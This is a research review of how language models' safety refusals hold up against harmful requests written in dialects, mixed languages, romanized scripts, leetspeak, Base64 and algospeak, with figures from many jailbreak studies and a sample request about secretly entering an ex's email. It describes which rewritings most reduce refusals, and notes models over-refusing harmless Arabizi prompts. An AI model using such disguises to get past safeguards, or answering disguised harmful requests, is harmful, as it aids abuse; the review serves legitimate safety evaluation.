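# Partial comprehension of harmful requests: are language models least safe on dialects, mixed languages, slang, typos and jargon?

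## What partial comprehension of harm means

Companies train large language models to decline some requests, such as help with fraud or instructions for a weapon. Most of this safety training and testing uses standard English, but people also write in dialects and creoles, mix two languages in a sentence, spell Arabic in Latin letters, and make typing mistakes. Studies since 2023 have found that models usually refuse less often when requests are written in these ways, but researchers disagree about why. One possible explanation is partial comprehension, meaning that a model may understand enough of a request to answer it but not enough to recognise that it should decline. If that is right, models should be least safe on text close to what they know well, and safer on languages they can hardly read.

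To understand the question "How can I get into my ex's email without her knowing?", a model has to identify the topic (an email account), the task (getting in) and the intent, which only the phrase "without her knowing" reveals. Without that phrase, the question could come from someone helping a former partner who has lost her password, and ordinary advice on account recovery would be harmless.

In Scots the question might be "How can I get intae ma ex's email wi'oot her kennin?" The words that identify the topic and the task are almost all English or respelled English, but the phrase about secrecy uses the Scots verb *ken*, to know. Someone who mixes English and Spanish might write "How can I get into my ex's email sin que ella se entere?", which again puts the topic and task in one language and the secrecy in the other. In Scottish Gaelic the whole sentence changes: "Ciamar a gheibh mi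 a-steach dhan phost-d aig mo sheann leannan gun fhios dhi?" A small model trained on little Gaelic may not even recognize that the question is about email, and it cannot give dangerous advice on a topic it has missed. A large current model probably reads all four versions without trouble, so the example shows only how a partial reading could miss the secrecy, which is the part that matters.

### Broad ability, narrow safety training

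In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text in an enormous collection and picks up dialects, scripts and codes that nobody set out to teach it. Safety training comes later and covers far less. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, write that it usually combines further training on examples of safe behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback (people compare answers, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones), and red-teaming, in which testers look for failures.

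Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) report in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* that the examples come mostly from English and Chinese. Of the 24 top-ranked models they looked at, all with published system reports, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports mentioned safety training and red-teaming in several languages. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. Among the causes they named for weak safety outside English were uneven pretraining and too few human judgements collected in the languages themselves. Uneven pretraining limits what a model can read, and the shortage of judgements limits what it learns to decline. Partial comprehension concerns harmful text that a model reads passably but is poor at declining.

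In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called this imbalance mismatched generalization, which occurs when safety training "fails to generalize to a domain for which capabilities exist". They also described competing objectives, a failure in which a model's training to be capable and follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. Their clearest example of mismatched generalization was Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read it, and the researchers, labelling by hand, marked 91% of its replies "unclear". The more capable GPT-4 could read it and gave harmful answers to 34% of the encoded requests, compared with 3% of the same requests in plain English. They concluded that larger models would not close such gaps, because safety training may not cover each new ability.

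Base64 looks nothing like a dialect, though, and the same experiment gives little support to the idea that the text closest to ordinary English is the most dangerous. Leetspeak, which is English with some letters swapped for digits, got harmful answers from GPT-4 only 9% of the time. ROT13, a letter-shifting cipher that GPT-4 mostly failed to follow, got them 16% of the time. Base64 got the most, although it looks the least like English, and GPT-4 could read it. The partial-comprehension hypothesis therefore needs to treat a text's distance from ordinary English separately from how hard the model finds it to read, and take both into account.

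### Near and far, and in what respect

A model's "distribution" is the range of examples it has learned from. A near-distribution input differs from the standard language of safety training but shares much of its vocabulary, grammar or spelling. A far-distribution input is in a language or encoding that the model has seen little of and understands poorly. Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that draws heavily on English, and Yoruba illustrate the difference. Native speakers working with Anyanwu and colleagues judged that Alibaba's Qwen3 32B understood 99% of harmful requests in English, 87% in Pidgin and 8% in Yoruba. They judged that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba requests, so a language that is far for one model can be near for another.

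Distance also has several dimensions, which can vary independently. Script is the easiest to isolate. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, translated harmful requests into 18 languages and then rewrote them in other scripts. Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, failed to refuse 14% of the requests in Korean, but 98% when the Korean was spelled in Latin letters with the same vocabulary and grammar. A single language can therefore be at several distances, depending on how it is written. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, treat Arabic as a family of written forms: the modern standard, regional dialects such as Egyptian and Levantine, romanized Arabic (known as Arabizi), and text with spelling noise.

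A language's similarity to a larger one is an imperfect guide to whether a model will refuse harmful requests in it. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested one mid-sized model on Belarusian, which is close to Russian and shares its Cyrillic script, and on Tajik, which Persian speakers can largely understand but which is written in Cyrillic rather than Persian's Arabic script. The model failed to refuse 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian and 92% in Tajik, against 5% in English. Tajik has more native speakers than Belarusian but much less digital text. Because the two languages differ in the amount of available text, in the larger language they resemble, and in whether they share its script, the comparison cannot show which difference caused the gap. The model may also have misread some of the Tajik requests.

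A request written entirely in standard English can still fall outside a model's safety training if recognizing the harm depends on local word meanings or background knowledge. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult for a person of Asian descent who, in the speaker's view, has taken on Western values. A spelling check or language detector would not flag it. Of the four categories of harm in the Nigerian study, the models understood requests for cultural stereotypes best in English (91%) and refused them least (18%). The models may have lacked the local knowledge to recognize the harm, or developers may never have trained them to decline many requests of this kind.

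### What can happen to a request

A model can respond to a harmful request in four ways. It can refuse, or it can give a usable answer, with specific content that would help someone cause the harm. It can also deflect by replying fluently about something else, usually because it has misread the question. Finally, it can produce unusable text. For example, Anyanwu and colleagues saw one model repeat a Yoruba prompt word for word and another loop on a Yoruba greeting.

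Counting only refusals can make misunderstanding look like a collapse of safety. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, sent 200 harmful requests, in Arabic and again in Arabizi, to ten open models (models anyone can download) of up to 27 billion parameters. The models refused 93% of the time in Arabic and 25% in Arabizi, but they addressed the request about 5% of the time in both, and 64% of the Arabizi replies were about something else. Even an on-topic reply isn't necessarily dangerous, since a warning about explosives counts as on topic. Across all six written forms in the experiment, which also covered Hindi and English, 116 of the 548 on-topic replies to harmful requests contained specific, usable harmful content.

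Unfamiliar writing can also cause models to refuse harmless requests. Zbib and colleagues measured refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately. On Arabizi, two of their five models, ALLaM and a version of Llama 3, still refused most harmful prompts (70% and 84%), but they also refused 45% and 50% of the harmless ones. A smaller Qwen model refused only 23% of the harmful prompts. Judged on harmful prompts alone, the Llama model looks like the most successful of the group, but it would refuse half the ordinary questions typed in Arabizi. Native speakers commonly use Arabizi for everyday writing online, so most people who encounter these errors are not trying to attack the models.

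A model that answers a harmful request in a language it knows poorly may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it and failed to act on it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, point out that the two look identical from outside. Bin Safi tried to separate them with a multiple-choice test in which the model picked out the meaning of a request without having to reply to it. The small model Qwen3-4B chose correctly for 78.5% of the Arabizi requests but refused 5% of them, compared with 94% in Arabic. So a model may be able to identify a request's meaning when asked for it and still not use that meaning in an ordinary reply. When partial comprehension is given as a cause of unsafe answers, it therefore has to refer to the meaning the model uses when it replies.

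### Three rival predictions

If partial comprehension is what makes models unsafe, risk should peak at intermediate comprehension. Standard English is safe because the model sees the harm, and a barely known language is fairly safe because the model cannot help. Trouble comes in between. (A formal version gives understanding the task and recognising the harm separate curves, and asks when the gap between them is widest.)

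On a simpler view, risk rises steadily the further a language is from English, because safety training becomes less effective while the model remains able enough to answer. The first results suggested this. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts, Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that translating harmful requests into languages with little training text raised their success rate against one widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Ifebi and colleagues report a similar rise for Llama 3.1 8B, from about 8% in the best-resourced languages to over 70% in poorly resourced ones.

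The last possibility is that the apparent risk from requests far from standard language is mostly misunderstanding. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) notes that a fall in refusals caused by a failure to parse the request "does not by itself indicate more harmful compliance". Ifebi and colleagues discarded incoherent replies but counted every other non-refusal as a success for the attacker, so fluent answers to the wrong question could have inflated their figures. Misunderstanding can also make a model look safer. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) coined "safety-by-failure" for models that gave fewer harmful answers in languages they handled less well, yet refused little, because they had not understood the instruction. Misreading can therefore make a model look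 unsafe when researchers count refusals and safe when they count harmful answers.

The Nigerian study includes an example for each prediction. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer, with the share the model understood in brackets. Each cell is based on about 120 replies.

| Model | English | Nigerian Pidgin | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 13% (99%) | 28% (87%) | 1% (8%) |
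| GPT-4o mini | 18% (50%) | 23% (55%) | 41% (72%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% (82%) | 46% (50%) | 11% (8%) |

Harmful answers from Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 8B peak in Pidgin, as partial comprehension predicts. GPT-4o mini gets steadily worse as the language gets further from English. Its comprehension scores oddly rise as the language gets harder, possibly because short refusals gave the annotators little sign of understanding. Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of the English requests and none of the Yoruba ones, but it understood only 8% of the Yoruba and gave fewer harmful answers than in English. That result fits both partial comprehension and misunderstanding, since both predict little usable harm in a language the model cannot read. The two explanations make different predictions for languages the model partly understands.

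Two other results do not fit the simpler accounts. Safety does not decline steadily with distance from English in Grok, xAI's family of models. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that Grok gave harmful answers to 22% of requests in English and 12% in Bengali, and removing replies that showed incomprehension changed these rates by less than one percentage point. Misunderstanding also does not explain the results for audio models in *SpeechJBB* (2026). Mixing languages in spoken requests cut the share of harmless requests that the models carried out from 71% to 56%, a sign that they understood less. Lower comprehension should also have reduced harmful answers, since a reply counted as harmful only if it addressed the request, but the rate rose from 16% to 21%.

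## When risk would peak at intermediate comprehension

As a language model's comprehension improves, it gets better both at giving useful help and at recognising when it should refuse. Whether risk peaks at intermediate comprehension depends on which of these abilities improves first. Two simple curves show how much the order matters.

### Two curves and their product

Let c stand for comprehension, on a scale from 0 (the model recovers nothing of the request's meaning) to 1 (it recovers everything a fluent reader would). R(c) is the chance that the model refuses a harmful request at that level of comprehension. U(c) is the chance that its reply is usable, if it does not refuse. The chance of a usable harmful answer is then

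H(c) = U(c) × (1 − R(c))

Researchers already score single replies in much this way. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a rubric in which a second language model judges whether a reply refuses and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula, which rescales the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, averages them, and sets the score to zero if the reply refuses. A compliant reply also scores zero if it gets the lowest rating on both.

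U and R need separate curves because one can change without the other. In an audit of replies to translated requests, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that failures to produce a usable answer rose from 8.2% to 22.0% of replies, while refusals stayed near 25%. The study's main judge had given genuine refusals and unusable text the same label, so without the audit the extra failures would have looked like refusals.

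Now suppose that both chances follow a logistic curve, which stays near zero, climbs around a threshold and levels off near one:

U(c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−12(c − 0.4)))

R(c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−12(c − 0.7)))

The chance that a reply is usable reaches 50% at a comprehension level of about 0.4, and the chance of a refusal reaches 50% at about 0.7. The slope of 12 sets how sharply each curve rises. These numbers are invented for illustration.

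| Comprehension | Usable if not refused (U) | Refused (R) | Usable harm (H) | H with the thresholds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | under 1% | 3% | under 1% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 3% | 49% | 1% |
| 0.55 | 86% | 14% | 74% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 1 | over 99% | 97% | 3% | under 1% |

Harm reaches 74% halfway between the two thresholds, where the model usually can help and usually does. At a comprehension level of 0.1, the model almost never refuses but can't give useful help, while at 1 it could help but nearly always refuses.

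### Which threshold comes first

The last column uses the same two curves with the thresholds swapped, so refusal begins at 0.4 and usefulness at 0.7. Harm still peaks at 0.55, but at only 2%, because a model that understands enough to help already understands enough to refuse. A large peak therefore requires usefulness to begin at a lower level of comprehension than refusal.

Risk still peaks when the gap between the thresholds is fairly small. With the same slope, a gap of 0.1 gives a peak of 42%, and even thresholds that coincide give 25%, because both chances are one half at the peak. Gentler curves flatten the peak. Halving the slope to 6 lowers it from 74% to 51% and raises the harm at full comprehension from 3% to 14%.

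There may also be no peak. If safety training barely covered some kind of text, a model might not refuse harmful requests written in it even when it fully understood them, and harm would then keep rising as comprehension improved. Base64 may be an example. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read it, and GPT-4, which could, gave more harmful answers.

The order probably varies by request. In the question about an ex's email, a model can give a usable answer if it understands the topic and the task, but to refuse it must also understand the phrase about secrecy, so it should be able to help before it can recognize a reason to refuse. Other requests contain one alarming word, such as the name of a nerve agent, that could trigger a refusal before the model has worked out what the person wants to know. Partial comprehension should therefore be most dangerous when only a small qualifying phrase reveals the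 harm, and least dangerous when the harm is obvious from the topic.

### A test on reworded misinformation

Some social media users write in algospeak, rewording their posts so that people will understand them but automatic moderation will not. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) describes this with the same mathematics as H(c), with "flagged" in place of "refused". It assumes that understanding and detection each fall along a logistic curve as the number of altered words rises, and it places the evader's best point where understanding multiplied by the chance of escaping detection is greatest. On that scale, the partial-comprehension hypothesis holds only if detection fails first, while the model can still recover the meaning.

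They wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and had GPT-4o pick the six words in each that most marked it as misinformation. A researcher then altered these words progressively, at five levels and with seven strategies, producing 700 sentences. Seven language models judged whether each sentence contained misinformation and, in a separate task, tried to restore the altered words. A sentence counted as understood if the restored words were at least 95% similar to the originals. A logistic curve fitted to each set of results gave the number of alterations at which half the sentences failed.

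The thresholds for GPT-4o-mini were as follows. Fit is the adjusted R², which is 1 for a curve that fits the data perfectly and below 0 for one that fits worse than a flat line.

| Strategy | Half of reconstructions fail at | Fit | Half of detections fail at | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code words | 0.85 | 0.99 | 2.71 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrase | 0.76 | 0.67 | 4.43 | 0.95 |
| Emoji | 1.46 | 0.42 | 3.78 | 0.99 |
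| Abbreviations | 4.07 | 0.69 | 4.33 | 1.00 |
| New words | 4.59 | 0.46 | 4.18 | 0.99 |
| Phonetic spelling | 6.00 | −0.91 | 5.20 | 0.98 |
| Unknown words | 6.00 | −1.94 | 6.00 | −1.06 |

The reconstruction and detection curves fit best, as a pair, for code words, where comprehension fails before detection, the reverse of what the hypothesis needs. A single code word cut correct reconstruction to 40%, but it took almost three to get half the sentences past detection. (Another table in the paper puts the detection threshold at 3.70, which widens the gap.) Multiplying the two fitted curves, as if the tasks were independent, gives at most about a 3% chance that the model reads the sentence and misses the misinformation, so there is almost no range in which this strategy produces both results.

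New words, which are altered spellings that happen to form another existing word, show the order that the hypothesis requires. However, the gap is only 0.41 of a word, on a scale measured in whole words, and the reconstruction curve fits poorly. The combined chance reaches 35% at five alterations, the heaviest rewording in the study, and is still rising there, so the data do not show a peak. The bottom two rows of the table provide little evidence about order, because a threshold of 6 lies outside the tested range and means that performance never fell below half.

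The other six models give the hypothesis a little more support. None of the seven shows the required order for code words, paraphrases or emoji. Four show it for new words, and in three of those (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast) the gap is much wider than in GPT-4o-mini. In these three, detection failed at 3.0 to 3.7 alterations, while reconstruction stayed above half throughout. Both of Claude's curves fit well, so its result is the clearest sign of a range in which a model can read a sentence and still miss the harm. The three models that lacked this order, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, lost half their reconstructions at the first altered word.

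Some of these thresholds are hard to trust. Several are at the limits of the fitting procedure, and a few are negative, which is impossible for a count of altered words. The Mistral and Qwen models, one with 8 billion parameters and the other with 32 billion, have identical reconstruction thresholds to four decimal places for five of the seven strategies. That suggests either a very coarse measurement or a mistake in the table.

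A model can flag a sentence it cannot reconstruct. Fillies and colleagues suggest that models can notice "anomalous patterns" without recovering the meaning. The unaltered words may also be enough, since a false claim about masks or vaccines can still look false with one word replaced. Similarly, in the nerve agent example, a cue to harm remains after the detail is lost.

Neither task measures exactly what the two-curve model describes. Restoring a word almost exactly is harder than following a sentence, and a model could grasp the claim from context and still name the wrong word, so the reconstruction thresholds probably understate comprehension. The detection task overstates how well models recognize harm in ordinary use, because its prompt tells the model to look for misinformation, whereas a model answering an ordinary request has to notice the harm unprompted. Bin Safi's results for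 Arabizi show how large that difference can be. Both errors make the hypothesis look weaker than it may be, so the code-word result is evidence against it but not conclusive. The sentences were also statements, not requests for help. Tests that compare a model's restatements of whole requests with its ordinary replies to the same requests come closer to testing the hypothesis.

### When a model learns to read a new code

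Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, measured language models' usefulness and safety on the same kind of text. They rewrote English by a fixed, reversible rule that kept all the content but made the text unlike ordinary writing, then taught the models to work with it. They used exam questions to measure how well the models could use the rewritten text, and a standard set of harmful requests to measure how safe they were.

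At first Llama 3 8B scored zero on the rewritten exams and gave no harmful answers to the rewritten requests, as both curves would predict for text it could not read. After training on harmless rewritten text alone, it scored about as well on rewritten exams as on plain English ones, with 73% against 70% in science and 64% against 67% in mathematics. It also gave harmful answers to 40% of rewritten requests, compared with 2% of plain ones. Including rewritten harmful examples in the training raised the rate to as much as 80%. Two commercial models learned the code from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Gemini 3 Flash then gave harmful answers to 43% of rewritten requests, compared with 2% of plain ones, and Claude 4 Sonnet to 12%, compared with 0%.

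Li and colleagues added noise to the code to make it harder to read, and tested a version of Llama 3 8B whose training had included some harmful examples. As they deleted more of the text, the model's mathematics score fell from 62% to 1% and its harmful answers fell from 64% to under 1%. This is the low-comprehension side of the predicted peak, where the model understands too little of a request to help with it. When the noise inserted extra material instead, harmful answers fell more slowly than the mathematics score. At 20% noise, the mathematics score was 10% and the rate of harmful answers was 61%. At 40% noise, they were zero and 36%. Solving a mathematics problem takes an exact reading, but the gist may be enough to answer a harmful request, so exam scores may overstate how well a model must understand a request to give useful help.

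The predicted drop in harm at high comprehension did not appear. Judging by the exams, Llama 3 8B understood the rewritten text as well as plain English, but it was still about twenty times as likely to give a harmful answer to the rewritten text. No single curve R(c) can produce that result, because it gives only one chance of refusal for each level of comprehension. The simplest fix is to let the refusal threshold vary with the kind of text, with a higher threshold for text that safety training has not covered. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 1 increases harm at full comprehension from 3% to 50%, with no change in usefulness. Harm would then peak on text that the model understands well, or even completely, but that its safety training covers poorly.

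Partial comprehension could still play a role, because the researchers could not tell whether the models were translating the code internally or had learned a shallower mapping that is enough for exam questions. A shallower mapping might lose the cues that mark a request as harmful. Their results also concern artificial codes, and they say that more natural changes to text still need testing.

*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) tested whether language models would produce derogatory terms in Bangla, and found that they did so more often and then less often as comprehension fell. Writing the Bangla in Latin letters cut comprehension from 89% to 84%, and "leakage", the share of cases in which the models failed to withhold the terms, rose to 95%. Spacing errors cut comprehension further, to 76%, and leakage fell to 69%. On inspection, the fall came from confusion and nonsensical replies,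 which the paper calls a "containment mirage". Partial comprehension predicts this pattern, but romanization and spacing errors differ in many ways besides how much a model understands, and two data points are too few to establish how leakage varies with comprehension.

### What one number hides

A single value of c measures how much of a request a model has understood, but not which part. In the email question, a model that misses "without her knowing" will explain how to recover an account. A model that misses "email" still understands that someone wants to get into something secretly, which could be enough for it to refuse but is not enough for it to give specific advice. The value of c might be 0.7 in both cases. The hypothesis is most plausible if unfamiliar writing tends to obscure the words about intent, which a general measure of comprehension cannot show.

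Average comprehension scores are also ambiguous. A score of 0.55 for a dialect could mean that the model half understands every request, which gives 74% harm in the worked example. It could also mean that the model fully understands 55% of the requests and none of the rest, which gives about 2% on the same curves. Most studies report the share of requests understood. The Nigerian study, for example, counts the requests a model understood but not those it partly understood. To locate a peak, researchers would need to score comprehension for each request and compare that score with the reply to that request.

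The refusal curve in the worked example also starts at zero. But unfamiliar writing alone can make a model refuse, as Zbib and colleagues found with harmless requests in Arabizi. Such refusals would reduce harm when the model understands a request poorly.

### Near and far in out-of-distribution detection

The idea that inputs close to a system's training data may be more troublesome than distant ones is older than research on chatbot safety. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of spotting inputs unlike the training data, so that the system can withhold judgement or call in a person. In *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) distinguished near cases, which resemble the training data in meaningful ways, from far cases, which are unrelated to it. For a system that diagnoses disease, a patient with an unusual combination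 of illnesses is a near case and a broken sensor is a far one. They noted that near cases are more common in practice.

Unfamiliar input that is close to the training data is also harder to detect. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. Winkens and colleagues' method scored 99.5% when the network was trained on photographs of animals and vehicles and the unfamiliar images were of house numbers. It scored 78.3% when the network was trained on 100 classes of animals, plants and objects and the unfamiliar images came from ten similar classes that were not among them. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raised the best score on that near task from 85% to 96% by starting from a network with much broader pretraining. Near inputs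 remain difficult to detect. According to *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), they activate a network's features in much the same way as familiar inputs, while far inputs activate fewer features and are easier to detect.

The parallel with harmful requests is looser than the shared words suggest. In *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a widely used set of benchmarks, a near case has the same style as the training data but a different meaning, such as a new kind of object in a similar photograph. A dialect or a misspelling changes the style and keeps the meaning. These detectors also look for inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize", whereas developers want refusals to carry over from English to Scots. A system that treated all Scots as suspect would fail the people who speak it.

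*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) is a closer match. It distinguishes semantic shift, where the features that determine the right answer change, from background shift, where only features such as style or subject change. The researchers trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews, then tested it on reviews of local businesses. It was 94% accurate on both and equally confident, so its confidence was almost useless for telling the two kinds of review apart (AUROC 57.5%). A separate measure of how unusual the wording was reached 98.7%. A language model that reads a dialect easily may likewise stay confident where its safety training is thin, even though the unfamiliar wording is easy to detect. When a classifier still works on the new text, the researchers suggest adapting it to that text instead of trying to detect the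 shift.

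## Telling misunderstanding apart from unsafe compliance

When a model refuses fewer harmful requests in a dialect than in standard English, it may be answering or misreading more of them. It may also refuse some requests without understanding them at all.

### What refusal counts hide

In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time, and they printed the start of a reply that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reports an attempt to reproduce this, in which the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent and contained nothing usable about explosives. Five people hired for the study then rated how far 1,361 replies to disguised requests had got past the safeguards, on a scale that ran from 0 to 1 after rescaling. Searching for refusal phrases, then a common way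 to score such replies, gave scores that averaged 0.48 higher than the human ratings.

One reason was that disguising a request can make a model worse at answering it. To show this without refusals affecting the results, the researchers disguised requests in 37 ways and gave them to Dolphin, a model further trained to undo its safety training. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions disguised in the same ways. The disguises that best stopped safety-trained models from refusing also tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's exam scores.

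The way a study measures success can reverse its result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and sent them to three small open models. Translation ranked first among eight methods, with a 96.0% success rate, when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success. The rate fell to 2.7%, and translation ranked last, when another model graded the replies using the StrongREJECT rubric. For Vicuna 7B, one of the models tested, 31 of the 50 replies that the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English, which is not a harmful answer. The 2.7% figure may still be too low, because nobody checked the StrongREJECT grades against human labels.

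Refusals can also fall equally in two models while harmful answers rise much more in one than in the other. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models in English and seven African languages and labelled each reply as refused, jailbroken (it did what the harmful request asked) or deflected. From English to the African languages, refusals fell by about 38 percentage points in both GPT-3.5 (from 56% to 18%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (from 81% to 43%). In GPT-3.5, the share of harmful answers barely changed, from 40% to 38%, while deflections rose from 4% to 44%. In Claude Haiku 4.5, harmful answers rose from 14% to 33%, so about half of the lost refusals became harmful answers.

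A low rate of harmful answers is also hard to interpret, because a model may be giving irrelevant or incoherent replies instead of refusing. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted these replies separately from refusals. Among 27 models it classes as local, those with fewer harmful answers tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent replies (a correlation of −0.81). This is partly arithmetic, because the shares of harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant or incoherent replies add up to 100%, so when one falls another has to rise. But refusals could have risen instead, and in many of these models they evidently did not.

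Refusals are ambiguous because models decline for different reasons. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) separates refusals where the model should not answer from those where it cannot, for example because information is missing or the request makes no sense. The distinction matters in languages that a model reads badly. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested four small models on harmful requests in Igbo, which they had to answer using a web page in Igbo. In an automated audit of the replies that contained no harm, only 9% rejected the task or offered a safe alternative, while 19% declined because of the language and 70% failed to produce a usable answer.

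Evasive replies are harder still to classify, because a model may give a vague answer on purpose or because it failed to recognise the harm. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) treats an evasive reply as a clear sign that the model failed to recognise the harm. In the audit just described, 51.5% of the harmless replies in Chinese and Hindi counted as language problems or failed answers. Leaving out vague, generic answers, which may have been deliberate, reduces that to 34.5%.

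### Measuring comprehension without a reply

Bin Safi set out to measure what models understood without relying on how they replied. The study tested ten open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 200 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of such requests. Each request appeared in three ordinary forms (Arabic, Hindi and English) and three rewritten ones.

Each rewriting helps rule out a different explanation. Arabizi has no standard spelling, so a model might fail on it because it has seen too few examples. ITRANS, a system for writing Hindi in Latin letters, follows a fixed mapping from Devanagari, the usual Hindi script, so a model could use the mapping to work out the original. Leetspeak is still English, so a model that fails on it cannot be failing because it doesn't know the language.

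Earlier work often counted a model as having understood a request if it either answered or refused. Bin Safi calls the share of such responses "engagement" and points out that the measure is circular. It can't show whether models refuse the requests they understand, because it already counts refusal as a sign of understanding. Two other tests avoid this problem.

In one test, the model rewrites the request in its native script, and a program compares the result with the known original, character by character. Five of six models restored more than 97% of the ITRANS requests. The standard was lenient, since a request counted as restored if it scored at least 0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Average similarity among those five models ranged from 0.77 to 0.93. A model could also convert letters by rule without understanding the sentence, so Bin Safi treats this score separately from comprehension.

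The other test is multiple choice. The model is given a rewritten request and four possible meanings in the native script. The three wrong options are the requests closest to the right one in wording and length, which Bin Safi calls near-paraphrases. The model doesn't write an answer. Its choice is whichever of the letters A to D it assigns the highest probability as the next piece of text. Small models often favour one letter whatever the question, so each of 50 requests appears four times, with the right answer in a different position each time.

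To check the format, Bin Safi also asked the models to find a word-for-word copy of a text among the options. Six of the 18 combinations of model and rewriting scored too low on this check, so the study reports no comprehension result for them. In the other 12, models identified the meaning more often than they engaged with the request, by 22.0 to 80.5 points. Ten of these 12 scored above 76% on the comprehension test, where guessing would give 25%. Qwen3-4B scored 78.5% on Arabizi, the form in which it refused only 5% of requests.

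Qwen3-4B's score of 78.5% probably overstates how much it understood. The score fell to 56.5% when the four options were in English instead of Arabic. Switching languages doesn't explain the drop, because the model matched ordinary Arabic to the same English options 97.5% of the time. The Arabic options may have let it match sounds or spellings. If the model knew some answers and guessed evenly at the rest, it recognised about 42% of the requests based on the lower score and 71% based on the higher one. Even 42% is far more than the 5% of requests it refused.

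A correct choice shows that a model can recover the topic and the task, but not that it has recognised the harm, which is what a model misses in partial comprehension. All four options were harmful requests, so the model could choose correctly without noticing what made any of them harmful. Picking a meaning from a list is also easier than working it out from the text alone.

### What replaced the refusals

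Almost none of the lost refusals turned into answers, although they should have if safety training worked only in the scripts it had covered. The table gives average outcomes for the ten models, as percentages of harmful requests.

| Outcome | Arabic | Arabizi | Hindi in Devanagari | Hindi in ITRANS | English | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 93.2 | 25.4 | 92.5 | 31.8 | 98.0 | 47.8 |
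| On topic | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Off topic | 1.2 | 64.2 | 1.4 | 57.5 | 0.1 | 51.8 |
| Unusable | 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A separate judge then checked the on-topic replies for specific, usable harmful content. No model produced it for more than 4.5% of requests in any rewritten form, compared with a maximum of 5.0% in an ordinary script. The per-model figures imply that 50 of 6,000 replies to rewritten requests contained usable harmful content, compared with 66 of 6,000 replies to ordinary ones. For these models, rewriting removed most of the refusals without making usable harmful replies more common.

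The ITRANS results are only weak evidence that usable harm peaks at intermediate comprehension. Gemma 2 2B engaged with 6% of the requests and gave no usable harm. Llama 3.1 8B engaged with 34% and gave usable harm for 4.5%, while Gemma 3 27B engaged with 94% and gave it for 2.0%. However, the last two rates represent only nine and four replies, and Qwen3-8B, which engaged with 31%, gave only one such reply. On Arabizi, Gemma 3 27B engaged with the most requests and also had the highest rate of usable harm, 4.0%.

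A refusal does not necessarily mean that a model understood the request. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, refused 59% of the ITRANS requests, more than any other model except Gemma 3 27B, but it could restore the native script for only 22.5% of them. It may read ITRANS better than it can write Devanagari, or it may refuse text that it cannot read.

Bin Safi also tested whether models refuse the particular requests whose meaning they recover, counting a request as recovered if the model chose correctly in at least three of the four positions. Models refused 18.0% of the recovered requests and 8.1% of the rest. The second figure is less reliable because it comes from only 160 cases, 72 of them from Llama 3.1 8B. But models did not refuse 82% of the recovered requests, which is stronger evidence that a model can have the meaning available and still not refuse.

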